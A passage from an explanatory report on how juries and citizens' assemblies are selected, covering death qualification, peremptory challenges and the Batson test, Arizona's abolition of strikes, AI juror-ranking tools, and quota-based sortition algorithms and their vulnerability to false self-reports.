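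The effect can also grow even if the rule stays the same. Support for the death penalty fell to 52% of Americans in 2025, a five-decade low, and was 41% among young adults. Many opponents would still consider a death sentence in an extreme case, but if more people come to reject it entirely, judges will remove more candidates.

### Asking about the task instead of the opinion

A question about willingness to apply the law can also select for a view on the merits, as the Edmunds Act's bar on believers in polygamy did. According to the figures in Lockhart, about 63 of every 100 people who would never impose death said they could still judge guilt fairly. Removing all 100 from the decision on guilt excludes those 63 in order to exclude the 37 who could not judge it fairly.

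It is better to ask candidates only about the decision the panel has to make. Marshall endorsed a lower court's suggestion to ask whether there is any reason they could not judge the defendant's guilt fairly on the evidence and the judge's instructions. But this relies on people recognising their own bias, and the short questions in Salerno and colleagues' experiments failed because people did not. The detailed questions predicted decisions better because they revealed people's opinions, so removing everyone who gave an unwelcome answer would mean choosing a panel for the verdict it is likely to reach.

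Judges can use detailed questions to decide whom to question further, and remove people only for what they say they would do as jurors. In a Massachusetts drug case, a candidate said she thought the system was "rigged" against young Black men. She told the judge that she could not put that belief aside but thought she could listen to the evidence. The judge removed her. In 2019 the state's highest court said that he should have asked whether she could assess the evidence fairly and apply the law while holding that belief. It upheld the conviction because the mistake had not harmed the defendant.

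In a drug trial, a judge could ask two questions instead of "Do you support the drug laws?": "If the prosecution proves everything the law requires, could you vote guilty, even if you dislike this law? If it fails to prove one part, could you vote not guilty, even if you think the defendant is dangerous?" These questions cover the juror's actual task and test whether a candidate would refuse to convict or refuse to acquit.

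A rule with even-handed wording can still remove more people from one side than the other. California courts also excluded people who would always vote for death, but surveys found that such people made up only about 1% of the population. A court should therefore record each question and answer, whom the judge tried to rehabilitate, and how many people were removed because of each question.

The timing of a question matters too. Haney (1984), in *Examining Death Qualification*, argued that the form and tone of the questions can create bias. In an earlier experiment, he had found that people who watched death qualification became more likely to think the defendant guilty, perhaps because a long discussion of punishment before the trial implies that the defendant will be convicted. A court could avoid this by seating extra jurors and asking about the death penalty only after a conviction. Jurors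 who could not consider a death sentence would still vote on guilt, and alternates would then replace them for sentencing.

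## Removing candidates without giving a reason

A candidate who promises to be fair will often survive a challenge for cause, even when one side's lawyer has good reason to doubt the promise. Peremptory challenges, also called strikes, let each side remove a few such candidates without proving anything. Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, report that the median American state gives each side six strikes in a felony trial without the death penalty.

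Supporters of strikes point out that few people will admit to a bias. When Arizona was considering abolishing strikes, the head of a state prosecutors' council asked what reasonable person would want to admit to a group of strangers that they could not be fair (radio station KAWC, 2021). Strikes also let a lawyer question a potential juror hard about a suspected bias, then remove that person if the questions offend them. A defendant who has removed the six people he feared most may also find it easier to accept the jury's verdict.

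The US Constitution does not require peremptory challenges. Congress at first gave them only to defendants. McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues recount in *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* that prosecutors' power to use them became fully established after the Civil War, when Black Americans could in principle serve on juries. Some prosecutors used the challenges to keep Black people off juries. In 1963 Alabama's supreme court remarked that Black people were commonly in the jury pool but lawyers always struck them.

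### Why strikes fall harder on a minority

Suppose a group makes up a sixth of the population, a court calls 24 candidates for a jury of twelve, and each side has six strikes. On average, four of the candidates belong to the group. A prosecutor who wants nobody from the group can remove all four and still have two strikes left. A defence lawyer who distrusts the majority can remove only six of its 20 members. All twelve jurors then come from the majority.

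The number of group members in the pool varies by chance, but about 91% of random pools would include six or fewer, so the prosecutor could strike them all in roughly nine trials out of ten. The defence cannot undo this, because strikes can only remove people.

Prosecutors strike Black candidates disproportionately. McMurdie and colleagues cite a study of capital trials in North Carolina in which prosecutors struck 52.6% of eligible Black candidates and 25.7% of all others. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, prosecutors in 2019 struck Black candidates at a rate 40% above their share of the pool. Defence lawyers there struck Black candidates at a rate more than 57% below that share and struck white candidates disproportionately.

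The two sides try to shift the jury in opposite directions, so their strikes may largely cancel out in the average racial make-up of juries, as research cited by Halper and Kashner suggests. But an average can hide individual trials in which strikes removed every minority candidate. Strikes can also change the mix of attitudes on a jury without changing its racial balance.

### How the order of strikes changes the jury

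Courts run strikes in two main ways. Under the struck method, lawyers question everyone before they remove anyone. Under strike-and-replace, they question one candidate or a small group at a time and must decide without knowing who comes next. Moro and Van der Linden (2021) modelled both in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*. Each candidate in their model has some probability of voting to convict, which the lawyers learn through questioning. The prosecution tries to maximise the jury's combined probability of conviction, and the defence tries to minimise it.

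Their simplest example has one juror and one strike per side. A minority of 10% of candidates are each between 0 and 50% likely to convict, and the rest are between 50% and 100% likely. Under the struck method, the lawyers see three candidates. The prosecutor removes the one least likely to convict, the defence removes the one most likely to, and the remaining candidate serves. A minority candidate gets the seat only if at least two of the three belong to the minority, which happens about 3% of the time.

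Under strike-and-replace, the first candidate might be a member of the majority with a 55% chance of voting to convict. The prosecutor strikes her, expecting a replacement more likely to convict. That uses up the prosecutor's last strike, so if the next candidate comes from the minority, the defence will keep him. Mistakes like this raise the minority's chance of the seat to 6.6%, still below the 10% it would have under a random draw.

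Moro and Van der Linden then simulated juries of twelve with six strikes per side, again with a 10% minority. The table gives the share of juries with at least one minority member.

| How far the groups' leanings differ | Struck method | Strike-and-replace | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely | 2% | 17% | 72% |
| Moderately | 38% | 47% | 72% |
| Mildly | 64% | 67% | 72% |

Strike-and-replace protects the minority better than the struck method does, but the advantage is small unless the groups differ sharply. Strike-and-replace is also much worse at removing extreme jurors. When the economists counted the 10% of people least likely to convict as extreme, fewer than 1% of juries chosen by the struck method included one, compared with 27% to 29% of strike-and-replace juries and more than 70% of randomly chosen juries.

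A court can ease this conflict by cutting the number of strikes. The economists simulated strike-and-replace with 2 to 18 strikes per side, in a population with a 20% minority and moderate differences between groups. For each number, the struck method with some smaller number of strikes was better at excluding extreme jurors and more likely to seat someone from the minority. This does not hold for every population, but it suggests that a designer who wants to keep strikes should consider the struck method with only a few.

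Giving both sides the same number of strikes can also make a jury more lopsided than the pool it is drawn from, a result that Flanagan proved in 2015 and Moro and Van der Linden extended. Suppose 16 of 24 candidates lean towards conviction and eight towards acquittal. If the defence strikes six of the 16 and the prosecution strikes six of the eight, the majority for conviction grows from two-thirds of the pool to five-sixths of the jury, or ten of its 12 members.

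By their formula, the chance that at least nine of twelve jurors come from the half of the population more inclined to convict is about 15% under the struck method and 7% under a random draw. Strikes tend to enlarge whatever majority reaches the courtroom, so they are a poor remedy for a skewed source list.

In the model, both lawyers know each candidate's leaning exactly. In practice they guess, often from group membership, so real strikes probably remove fewer extreme jurors than strikes in the simulations do.

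### The Batson test

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court barred prosecutors from striking candidates because of their race and set out a three-step test:

1. The defence points to facts that suggest discrimination, such as a high rate of strikes against Black candidates.
2. The prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason for each strike.
3. The defence can argue that the reason is a pretext, and the judge decides whether it was the real one.

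Later rulings extended the ban to strikes based on sex and to strikes by the defence. They also let defendants object when the struck candidate is of a different race from their own.

The second step is easy to satisfy, because the reason need not be persuasive or even plausible. A prosecutor can say that a candidate arrived late, avoided eye contact or has a relative in prison. In the third step, the judge must decide whether the prosecutor, a colleague, is lying or has acted on a bias he does not recognise in himself. Justice Stephen Breyer described one defendant's objection that took 17 years and went before 23 judges, of whom six found discrimination and 16 did not.

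Objections rarely succeed. McMurdie and colleagues report that by 2010 more than 100 defendants in Tennessee had made them, and none had won a reversal on appeal. Arizona's appeals courts found an error in 4.4% of the cases they considered. Together with the gap in strike rates in places like North Carolina, this low success rate suggests that judges miss a good deal of discrimination. The success rate alone does not prove this, because some of the claims were surely weak.

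In 1986, Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the decision in *Batson* but wrote that only abolishing peremptory challenges would end the racial discrimination they allowed in jury selection.

### Flowers and Pitchford

The test works best when there is a long record. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same four murders, and over those trials the prosecution struck 41 of the 42 Black candidates it could have struck. At the sixth trial, the prosecution asked a total of 145 questions of the five Black candidates it struck and 12 of the eleven white jurors who served. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the trial judge had clearly erred in finding that race was not a substantial motive for striking one of the Black candidates.

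Most defendants have only one trial to cite. Terry Pitchford, who is Black, faced a capital murder charge over a 2004 robbery in Grenada County, Mississippi, in which a white store owner died. The county was about 40% Black. The prosecutor struck four of the five Black candidates, and a jury of eleven white people and one Black person sentenced Pitchford to death. Denning (2026) notes in *Case Summary* that the prosecutor and judge were the same as in Flowers's case.

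When Pitchford's lawyers objected, the prosecutor said that one candidate had come back 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and the fourth was a young, unmarried father like Pitchford. The judge called each reason race-neutral and moved on. The lawyers raised the matter again after jury selection, but the judge said their objections were already clear in the record. Mississippi's supreme court later held that Pitchford had given up the right to argue that the reasons were a pretext, because his lawyers had not argued this at trial.

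In *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four on 28 May to reverse a ruling against Pitchford. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that the trial judge had skipped the third step of the three-step test, and that the state court had unreasonably found that Pitchford had waived his argument. The Court did not decide whether the prosecutor had discriminated, change the test, or order a new trial. It sent the case back to the lower courts without specifying what they should do.

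Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent argued that the lawyers relied only on the number of strikes and never compared the struck Black candidates with white ones who stayed. One of the lawyers later said she had failed to challenge the prosecutor's reasons. Federal law also requires great deference to state courts in such cases. The dissent's reading of the transcript is plausible, since a lawyer with a comparison to make could have stated it in a sentence. But under either reading, the trial judge never ruled on whether the prosecutor's reasons were genuine.

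The judge could have done the necessary check fairly simply, by asking whether any white candidate who stayed had a brother with a conviction or was also a young, unmarried parent. Pitchford's lawyers claimed after the trial that some white jurors were in similar circumstances. A court that keeps a table of every candidate's relevant answers, with the strikes marked, could make this comparison before the jury is sworn.

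In Grenada County, the defence also complained that the pool was disproportionately white before the strikes. The Supreme Court did not consider this separate claim.

### Limiting the reasons

Some states have tried to fix the test by making it depend less on a lawyer's motives. Under a rule Washington's supreme court adopted in 2018, the judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer *could* view race or ethnicity as a factor, even without proof of intent. The rule presumes that some common reasons are invalid, including a candidate's distrust of the police or past contact with them. A lawyer who objects to a candidate's demeanour must notify the court and the other side so that one of them can corroborate the behaviour.

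California's law, which took effect for criminal trials in 2022 and civil trials in 2026, lists more suspect reasons and protects more groups, including religious and sexual minorities. Its standard is a little easier on lawyers. A strike fails if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person *would* see the protected trait as a factor. A judge who upholds an objection can seat the candidate, restart the selection, declare a mistrial or give the other side extra strikes.

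Critics of Washington's rule said that almost anything "could" look like a factor, so judges might refuse every strike. The rule has had some effect. McMurdie and colleagues cite a count showing that Washington's appeals courts reversed only one decision on a peremptory challenge between 1995 and 2017, and at least eight after the new rule. But reversals measure how strictly courts enforce a rule, not whether juries became more representative. The state's chief justice thought the rule was reducing discrimination but still favoured abolishing peremptory challenges.

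The list of suspect reasons is probably the most useful part. In a city where police stop Black residents more often, a rule that lets lawyers strike anyone with a bad experience of the police will remove more Black candidates, whatever the lawyers intend. Lawyers can still look for reasons not on the list, so a court would need to update it.

### Abolishing the strikes

England and Wales abolished peremptory challenges in 1988. Prosecutors there kept a separate power to ask a juror to "stand by", which has much the same effect, although official guidelines confine it to rare cases. Canada abolished peremptory challenges in 2019, and two groups that wanted less racism in the courts disagreed about the change. The Canadian Association of Black Lawyers argued that Black defendants needed the challenges for their protection, while Aboriginal Legal Services argued that lawyers used them to exclude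 Indigenous jurors.

Arizona became the first American state to abolish peremptory challenges, for jury selections beginning in January 2022. Its supreme court also changed how candidates are questioned. Judges must give enough time to lawyers who ask to question candidates, and the rules encourage questionnaires written for the particular case. They also advise judges not to coax candidates into promising to be fair. Any effect since then may come from the combination of these changes.

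Harawa, in *Facile Racial Justice*, warns that abolishing strikes is not necessarily a victory for racial justice, because racism adapts. A lawyer who can no longer strike a candidate can try to have that person removed for cause, and judges in North Carolina already removed candidates of colour for cause more often than white ones. A designer who abolishes strikes therefore needs to watch removals for cause more closely.

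### What changed in Arizona

McMurdie and colleagues compared Maricopa County's trials before and after the change. McMurdie, an appeals court judge, had helped write the petition for abolition, so he was not neutral, but readers can check the counts in the article.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hung juries in criminal trials | 27 of 409 | 13 of 195 |
| Mistrials in criminal trials | 23 of 451 | 3 of 195 |
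| Charges ending in conviction, among jury verdicts | 82% | 79% |
| Average time to select a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
| Average length of a criminal trial | 7.0 days | 7.2 days |
| Candidates needed per seated juror | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The "before" figures are from 2019, except in the last three rows, which use 2018 and 2019. The "after" figures are from 2022, except the conviction rate, which runs to April 2023.

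These numbers give little support to critics who expected longer trials and more deadlocks. They are weaker evidence that biased jurors stayed off juries, because a biased juror who agreed with the other eleven would not cause a deadlock.

Juries also became somewhat more representative after abolition. The gap between the non-white share of the pool and of the final jury shrank by about a third in criminal cases and a sixth in civil ones. Excuses for hardship and removals for cause probably explain the remaining two-thirds in criminal cases. For Hispanic people, the gap shrank considerably in criminal cases but grew in civil ones.

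The comparison has no control group. The pandemic came between the two periods, Arizona raised jurors' pay in September 2022, and the number of criminal trials fell by more than half, so the cases may have been different.

Halper and Kashner dealt with some of these problems by comparing Maricopa County with New Mexico, a neighbouring state that kept peremptory challenges. They collected court records from both places and inferred from surnames which defendants were Hispanic. They then measured how much more often juries convicted Hispanic defendants than others facing the same charges, and whether this gap changed more in Maricopa County after January 2022. A change that affected both places equally, such as a shift in regional attitudes, would cancel out.

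The gap in New Mexico stayed flat. In Maricopa County, the conviction rate for Hispanic defendants fell by 13.3 percentage points relative to other defendants, with a standard error of 5 points. The 95% interval is roughly 3.5 to 23 points, so the direction of the change is fairly certain but its size is still unclear. An overall conviction rate like the one McMurdie and colleagues reported could easily hide such a change.

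Before strikes were abolished, juries were about 8 points more likely to convict Hispanic defendants than others, and afterwards they were about 6 points less likely. This reversal could be partly chance. The evidence against Hispanic defendants who went to trial may also have been weaker, in which case equal conviction rates would have been unfair to them. Or jurors chosen without strikes may favour Hispanic defendants. The records contain nothing about the jurors, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

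The estimate also depends on the assumption that the relative strength of the cases stayed the same. Halper and Kashner found no sign that Hispanic defendants had become more or less likely to plead guilty or go before a jury. They also found no effect in trials decided by a judge alone, but the standard error was 22 points, so they could have missed a large effect.

A comparison between judges is more convincing. Before 2022, courtrooms with an unusually large gap in one four-year period tended to have one in the next. This pattern disappeared after strikes were abolished, as one would expect if strikes had helped sustain it. This also fits the Florida pool study, where strikes may explain why candidates who never sat mattered.

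Judges and lawyers disagree about the reform. Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025), in *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, surveyed 195 people who work in the state's courts. Judges supported the change, largely because they found it more efficient. Trial lawyers objected to losing control over jury selection and thought trials had become less fair. The judges' approval should not count for too much, because they gain power when removing a juror depends almost entirely on their rulings, as it does without peremptory challenges.

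Defence lawyers are divided. Gordon (2024) interviewed public defenders for *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona* and concluded that the reform was workable. When legislators tried to bring strikes back in at least some cases, prosecutors generally supported the change and many defence lawyers did not, according to KJZZ's *Why defense attorneys are split on Arizona's new jury selection rule*. These preferences fit the conviction data, because prosecutors seem to have gained most from strikes. The bill passed a committee but failed in a vote of the full House.

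On this evidence, a court that questions candidates well and has a judge willing to remove people for cause can probably do without strikes. The case for keeping a few is stronger where judges accept any candidate's promise to be fair.

### Software that ranks jurors

Lawyers have long used consultants to decide whom to strike, and now they also use software. ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors* describes companies, such as Magna Legal Services, Momus Analytics and Vijilent, that use AI to collect and filter information about candidates from the internet, including social media. A lawyer could not do this research cheaply in the short time available for voir dire. Speakers at a 2026 conference of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for lawyers, also recommended commercial databases of public records, according to ABA Journal's *How trial lawyers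 can utilize tech to give them an edge* (2026).

It is unclear how well such rankings predict verdicts. For Vice's *This company is using racially biased algorithms to select jurors*, lawyers, jury consultants and researchers reviewed a patent application by Momus. They thought the software drew on demographic details with no reliable link to how a juror would decide, and that using some of the data might breach the ban on selecting by race or sex. If the tools become accurate, lawyers will come closer to the perfect knowledge that Moro and Van der Linden assumed. Strikes would then remove extreme jurors more reliably, but also remove more of any minority whose views differ sharply from the majority's.

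The ABA's Formal Opinion 517, an ethics opinion issued in July 2025, addresses these tools but does not ban them. According to ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*, a lawyer who makes unlawfully discriminatory strikes commits misconduct if the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that they are unlawful. This applies even when the lawyer is following a client's orders, a consultant's advice or a program's ranking. Because a program might discriminate without the lawyer's knowledge, the opinion says lawyers should use due diligence to gain "a general understanding of the methodology" behind it.

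The opinion applies only in states that have adopted a version of the model rule it interprets, as Herman points out in *Steve Herman Examines ABA's Formal Opinion on Discrimination in Jury Selection*. A judge's finding of a *Batson* violation does not automatically prove misconduct, because disciplinary cases require stronger evidence. The opinion also lets lawyers strike people for their age, marital status, disability or socioeconomic status where no other law forbids it, according to a digest by the law firm McGuireWoods.

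A lawyer who understands in general how such a program works may still miss discrimination. A program that never receives a candidate's race could still infer it from an address, a school and a list of friends, and its maker could truthfully say that race was not an input. The lawyer would learn more by running the program on several hundred past candidates whose race and sex are known and checking which groups it recommends striking. If it flagged 40% of Black candidates and 20% of white ones, the lawyer would have to find out why before relying on it. Courts could require the same test and order each side to disclose any ranking it used. A judge applying *Batson*'s third step could then compare the reason a lawyer gives with the score the lawyer saw.

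## Using volunteers and quotas to fill a citizens' assembly

Most people invited to a citizens' assembly ignore the invitation, and the organiser chooses from the rest without lawyers striking anyone. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that typically only 2 to 5% of people contacted are willing to serve.

People who accept a random invitation join the pool by filling in a form about characteristics such as age and education. A computer program, called the selection algorithm, then picks people from the pool to form a panel that meets the organiser's quotas.

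Climate Assembly UK advised Parliament in 2020 on reaching net zero greenhouse gas emissions. To recruit its members, the organisers sent 30,000 letters. Four-fifths went to households chosen at random from all UK addresses, and the rest went to random households in the most deprived areas, where the organisers expected fewer replies. The letters reached an estimated 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,727 volunteered for 110 places.

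The invitation stage is harder in countries such as Germany, where municipalities hold people's contact details. Organisers can draw people from only a limited number of towns, so they need to choose towns in a way that still gives every resident of the country the same chance of an invitation. Gölz, Maly and colleagues developed several algorithms for this in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*.

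### Why a simple lottery from the pool fails

Volunteers differ from the people who ignore the letter. In the climate assembly's pool, Flanigan and colleagues estimated that people who were highly educated, older, urban, male or non-white were more likely to accept. *Online Selection of Diverse Committees* (2021) reports that women and people aged 34 or under were underrepresented among the volunteers for an earlier British assembly on Brexit.

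A simple lottery among the volunteers would pass these differences on to the panel. On average, 2.9% of the people the climate assembly's letters reached joined the pool, but the estimate for the least willing type of person in the pool was 0.78%. Such a lottery would have given a person of that type about a quarter of the average person's chance of serving.

The gap was even wider for opinions. Only four people in the pool said they were not at all concerned about climate change, although their share of the population would have given them about six seats. A simple lottery would have had about a 75% chance of seating none of them. Quotas alone could not have filled six seats from four people, so the organisers would have had to send many more letters.

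### A panel of ten

A small invented example shows what quotas do to people's chances. Suppose that half of a town's adults have a degree and half support a plan to ban cars from the centre, and that the two traits are unrelated. The town wants a panel of ten, and 100 people volunteer:

| | Support the ban | Oppose the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 49 | 25 |
| No degree | 25 | 1 |

A simple lottery gives each volunteer a 10% chance of selection, but the average panel has 7.4 graduates and 7.4 supporters of the ban. To correct this, the town might require five graduates and five non-graduates. Each of the 74 graduates then has a 6.8% chance of selection, and each of the 26 non-graduates has a 19.2% chance. No algorithm can make these chances equal while meeting the quota.

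| Quotas | Average number of graduates | Average number of supporters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Education | 5 | 8.1 |
| Education and opinion | 5 | 5 |

The education quota makes the panel more lopsided on the ban, because 25 of the 26 non-graduates who volunteered support it. An organiser who wanted the ban to pass could set only an education quota and defend it as fair. Adding an opinion quota changes a likely eight-to-two majority for the ban into an even split.

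The two quotas together allow only two kinds of panel. One has five graduate opponents and five non-graduate supporters. The other has four of each, plus the only non-graduate opponent and one graduate supporter. So the 49 graduate supporters, almost half of the pool, get at most one seat, and only when the non-graduate opponent also serves. How often that happens depends on the algorithm.

### How the algorithms divide the chances

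Older algorithms are greedy: they add one person at a time, choosing whoever looks best at that step. A simple version finds the category with the fewest remaining volunteers per unfilled seat and picks someone from it at random. If the program can no longer form a valid panel, it starts again. These algorithms are designed only to find a panel that meets the quotas, so nobody controls each volunteer's chance of being selected.

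In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used greedy algorithm on the pools of ten real assemblies. In eight of them, at least one volunteer had no more than about a 0.3% chance of being selected, while the average chance was between 6% and 27%. The volunteers least likely to be selected had many traits that were common in the pool, like the graduate supporters in the example. Such people are more likely to volunteer, but not by nearly enough to offset odds of selection that were typically over 100 times worse than average.

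Their replacement, Leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The program starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then adds the panel that would improve the lottery most, and repeats this until no further panel helps. It draws one panel from the final lottery. In the ten pools, the lowest chance rose to between 26% and 65% of what a simple lottery would have given. The Sortition Foundation, a British nonprofit that recruits assemblies, had used Leximin for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

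Leximin does not limit the highest chances. In the town example, the graduate supporters have the best chance of selection if the non-graduate opponent always serves, so Leximin guarantees that person a seat. Another algorithm, Minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible but ignores the lowest ones. Baharav and Flanigan ran Minimax on nine real pools in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), and in eight of them it left at least one volunteer with no chance of selection.

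Baharav and Flanigan proposed a compromise called Goldilocks, which chooses the lottery with the smallest value of

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

The first term grows when someone's chance is too high, and the second when someone's chance is too low. In the example, the average chance is 10%. If the non-graduate opponent serves with probability p, each graduate supporter has a chance of p/49, and the sum is 10p + 4.9/p. The sum is smallest at p = 0.7, which gives the opponent a 70% chance, seven times the average, and each graduate supporter a 1.4% chance, a seventh of the average.

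In seven of the nine real pools, Goldilocks came within 10% of the best possible values for both the lowest and the highest chance of selection. In four of the pools, though, the quotas guaranteed somebody a seat whatever the algorithm. Baharav and Flanigan also showed that organisers can convert the result into a draw from 1,000 numbered panels with almost no change to the highest and lowest chances. This lets the public check everyone's chances.

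*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), the newest approach, drops the goal of giving volunteers equal chances. It makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely, which gives the lottery the greatest possible entropy, or randomness. The rule is easy to explain as drawing ten names at random and starting over until a panel meets the quotas. In the town example, this would take about 1,600 attempts on average. Real assemblies often have 20 to 30 quotas, which makes this procedure too slow, so the algorithm uses a faster method of counting valid panels that gives the same result. It worked in 78 of 86 real cases and failed only where there were unusually many quotas.

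Maximum entropy gives an organiser less room to steer the panel than Leximin or Goldilocks does. Many lotteries can match on every volunteer's chance of selection but combine people differently, so that two particular volunteers always serve together in one lottery and never in another. Under Leximin and Goldilocks, details of the software determine which of these lotteries is used. Under maximum entropy, the quotas determine the whole lottery, so the organiser has nothing left to adjust. Individual chances are less equal than under Leximin, but more equal than under the greedy algorithm. A variant lets the organiser fix the individual chances first and then maximises the remaining randomness.

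The table shows the results of each method for the town's panel with both quotas. The last column shows a graduate supporter's chance of being selected if they falsely claim to be a non-graduate opponent.

| Method | Non-graduate opponent | Each graduate supporter | Everyone else | Graduate supporter who lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 32% | 0.6% | 19% | 30% |
| Leximin | 100% | 2.0% | 16% | 100% |
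| Minimax | 19% | 0.4% | 19% | 19% |
| Goldilocks | 70% | 1.4% | 17% | 49% |
| Maximum entropy | 74% | 1.5% | 17% | 57% |

### Lying to get a seat

Under Leximin, a graduate supporter can raise their chance of selection from 2% to 100% by submitting one false form. The panel then has six supporters and four opponents, though it is still recorded as having five of each. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* that Leximin is highly vulnerable to such lies, and confirmed their results on eight real datasets.

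A volunteer can lie to improve their chances of selection without seeing the pool. Anyone who has read that assemblies struggle to find climate sceptics can guess that claiming to be one will help. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that people who misreport usually claim to belong to more marginalised groups, especially ones that are hard to check, and that they seem to act alone. These are anecdotes, and nobody appears to have measured how common the lies are. An assembly with real power would give campaign groups a reason to coach their supporters.

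With some algorithms, volunteers can gain less by lying when the pool is larger. If a fixed share of volunteers lie and every type of person remains common in the pool, quadrupling the pool roughly halves the most that a liar can gain under Goldilocks, while Leximin offers no such protection. De Azevedo and Gölz proved a similarly strong result for maximum entropy. An organiser who sets quotas for traits that are hard to verify should therefore avoid Leximin, even though it is the fairest to honest volunteers.

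Checking volunteers' forms is a more direct defence against false answers. Organisers can ask for a degree certificate or proof of age, but they cannot verify a volunteer's opinions.

### Choosing the quotas

Every algorithm takes the quotas as given, so the organiser makes the most important choices before the program runs. The main one is whether to set quotas for opinions. In the town example, leaving them out gives supporters of the ban an average of eight seats out of ten. The Swedish evidence from Gothenburg also suggests that people's views on the subject of a case can matter more than their age or education. Some organisers already set quotas for opinions. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, give the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to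 20 undecided voters.

Opinion quotas have problems beyond lying. People's opinions can change between the form and the first meeting, and the organiser decides which opinion to ask about. A panel balanced on concern about climate change could still lean heavily towards or against a carbon tax. Another objection, on principle, is that an assembly should start from a fair sample of people and accept whatever opinions they hold. But a pool of volunteers is not a fair sample, and selecting from it without an opinion quota preserves any skew in the volunteers' opinions. When a topic clearly affects who volunteers, as climate change did, an opinion quota seems worth the risk of some false answers.

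The way an organiser draws the categories can also hide a gap. These are the climate assembly's figures for the people who were least worried:

| Concern about climate change | UK population | Assembly members |
|---|---|---|
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 14.5% (16 people) |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 2.7% (3 people) |
| Both together | 14.4% | 17.3% (19 people) |

Climate Assembly UK correctly stated that these two groups together were slightly overrepresented, but the most sceptical group had only about half its proportional share. Readers could see this because the organisers published a figure for each group instead of combining them into a single "not concerned" category.

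Quotas for single traits also miss combinations of traits. If the town's panel matched its population, two or three of the ten members would be non-graduates who oppose the ban, but the panel can meet both quotas with one such person or none. Ebadian and Micha (2024) explain in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* that adding a quota for every combination is impossible. The climate assembly's seven characteristics had 8,640 possible combinations, and the assembly had 110 seats.

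Ebadian and Micha propose replacing the categories with a measure of how similar any two people are, then choosing a panel so that every large group of similar people has someone like them on it. This protects groups that nobody thought to name. But someone still has to decide whether a ten-year difference in age matters more than a difference in income, and the public would find that decision harder to understand than a list of quotas.

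### Are quotas worth having?

The main argument for quotas is that they guarantee a representative mix of members, which a lottery can only make likely. Even if everyone agreed to serve, a random panel of ten from a town where half the residents are graduates would have eight or more graduates about 5% of the time. People on the losing side of a decision may also accept it more readily if they see that members like themselves took part.

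Critics answer that equal chances are the whole point of a lottery. In the town example, the quotas reduce a graduate supporter's chance from 10% to at most 2% because of traits unrelated to that person's fitness to serve. This is a real drawback, but a simple lottery from the pool equalizes chances only among volunteers. Some types of people are much less likely to volunteer, and quotas partly offset the resulting inequality across the whole population.

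Flanigan and colleagues tried to correct completely for people's unequal willingness to volunteer. They used survey data to estimate how likely each type of person was to volunteer, then gave each volunteer a chance of selection in inverse proportion to that estimate. A volunteer from a group half as likely to volunteer as another would be twice as likely to be picked from the pool. In a simulation based on the climate assembly, this method gave everyone in the population almost the same chance of serving. The greedy algorithm with quotas gave some people less than half of an equal chance and others up to 1.3 times an equal chance. The weakness of the new method is that a volunteer's chance depends on a statistical model that few people could check.

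A second objection is that a person who fills a quota may not be typical of the group. Someone who distrusts politicians but gives up four weekends to advise them is probably unlike most people who distrust politicians. Neither quotas nor any algorithm can correct this, because the typical members never joined the pool. The only remedy is to persuade more of them to accept an invitation, through payment, childcare, reminders or visits.

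Quotas also let the organiser bias the panel through the choice of categories. Abolishing quotas would not remove that power, because an organiser could still bias the pool of volunteers by choosing where to send letters or how to describe the topic. It makes more sense to keep the quotas but publish them, with the reasons for each, before the first invitation goes out. At that point the organiser does not know who will volunteer, so cannot adjust the categories to suit the pool.

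### Replacing people who drop out

Some members withdraw in the weeks before an assembly meets, and others fail to appear. Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates in 25 American and Canadian assemblies and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with the least education or without permanent housing dropped out more often. A panel that met every quota when the computer picked it can therefore be skewed when it first meets.

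Organisers deal with dropouts in several ways. Some pick a full second panel as alternates and pay them to attend the first day. Others pick a few extra people from groups that tend to drop out. Climate Assembly UK used five of its 110 places in this way, and replaced people who withdrew before the first weekend with the closest match it could find in the pool. This is sensible, but if several people match equally well, someone has to choose between them.

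Assos and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real data, it kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods while needing fewer alternates. However, the algorithm involves no lottery, and Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, point out that it often guarantees particular people a place. Their own method picks a panel that can withstand dropouts while keeping every volunteer's chance of selection between limits that the organiser sets. Narrower limits tend to leave the panel further from its quotas.

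### Seven replacements in Ireland

Replacements caused the best-documented recruitment failure in a national assembly. Red C, a market research company, recruited the 99 ordinary members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly door to door. It chose small districts at random. In each, an interviewer started at a random address and called at houses at a fixed interval, looking for people who fitted quotas for sex, age and social class. Interviewers were not allowed to accept applications or recruit friends or relatives together.

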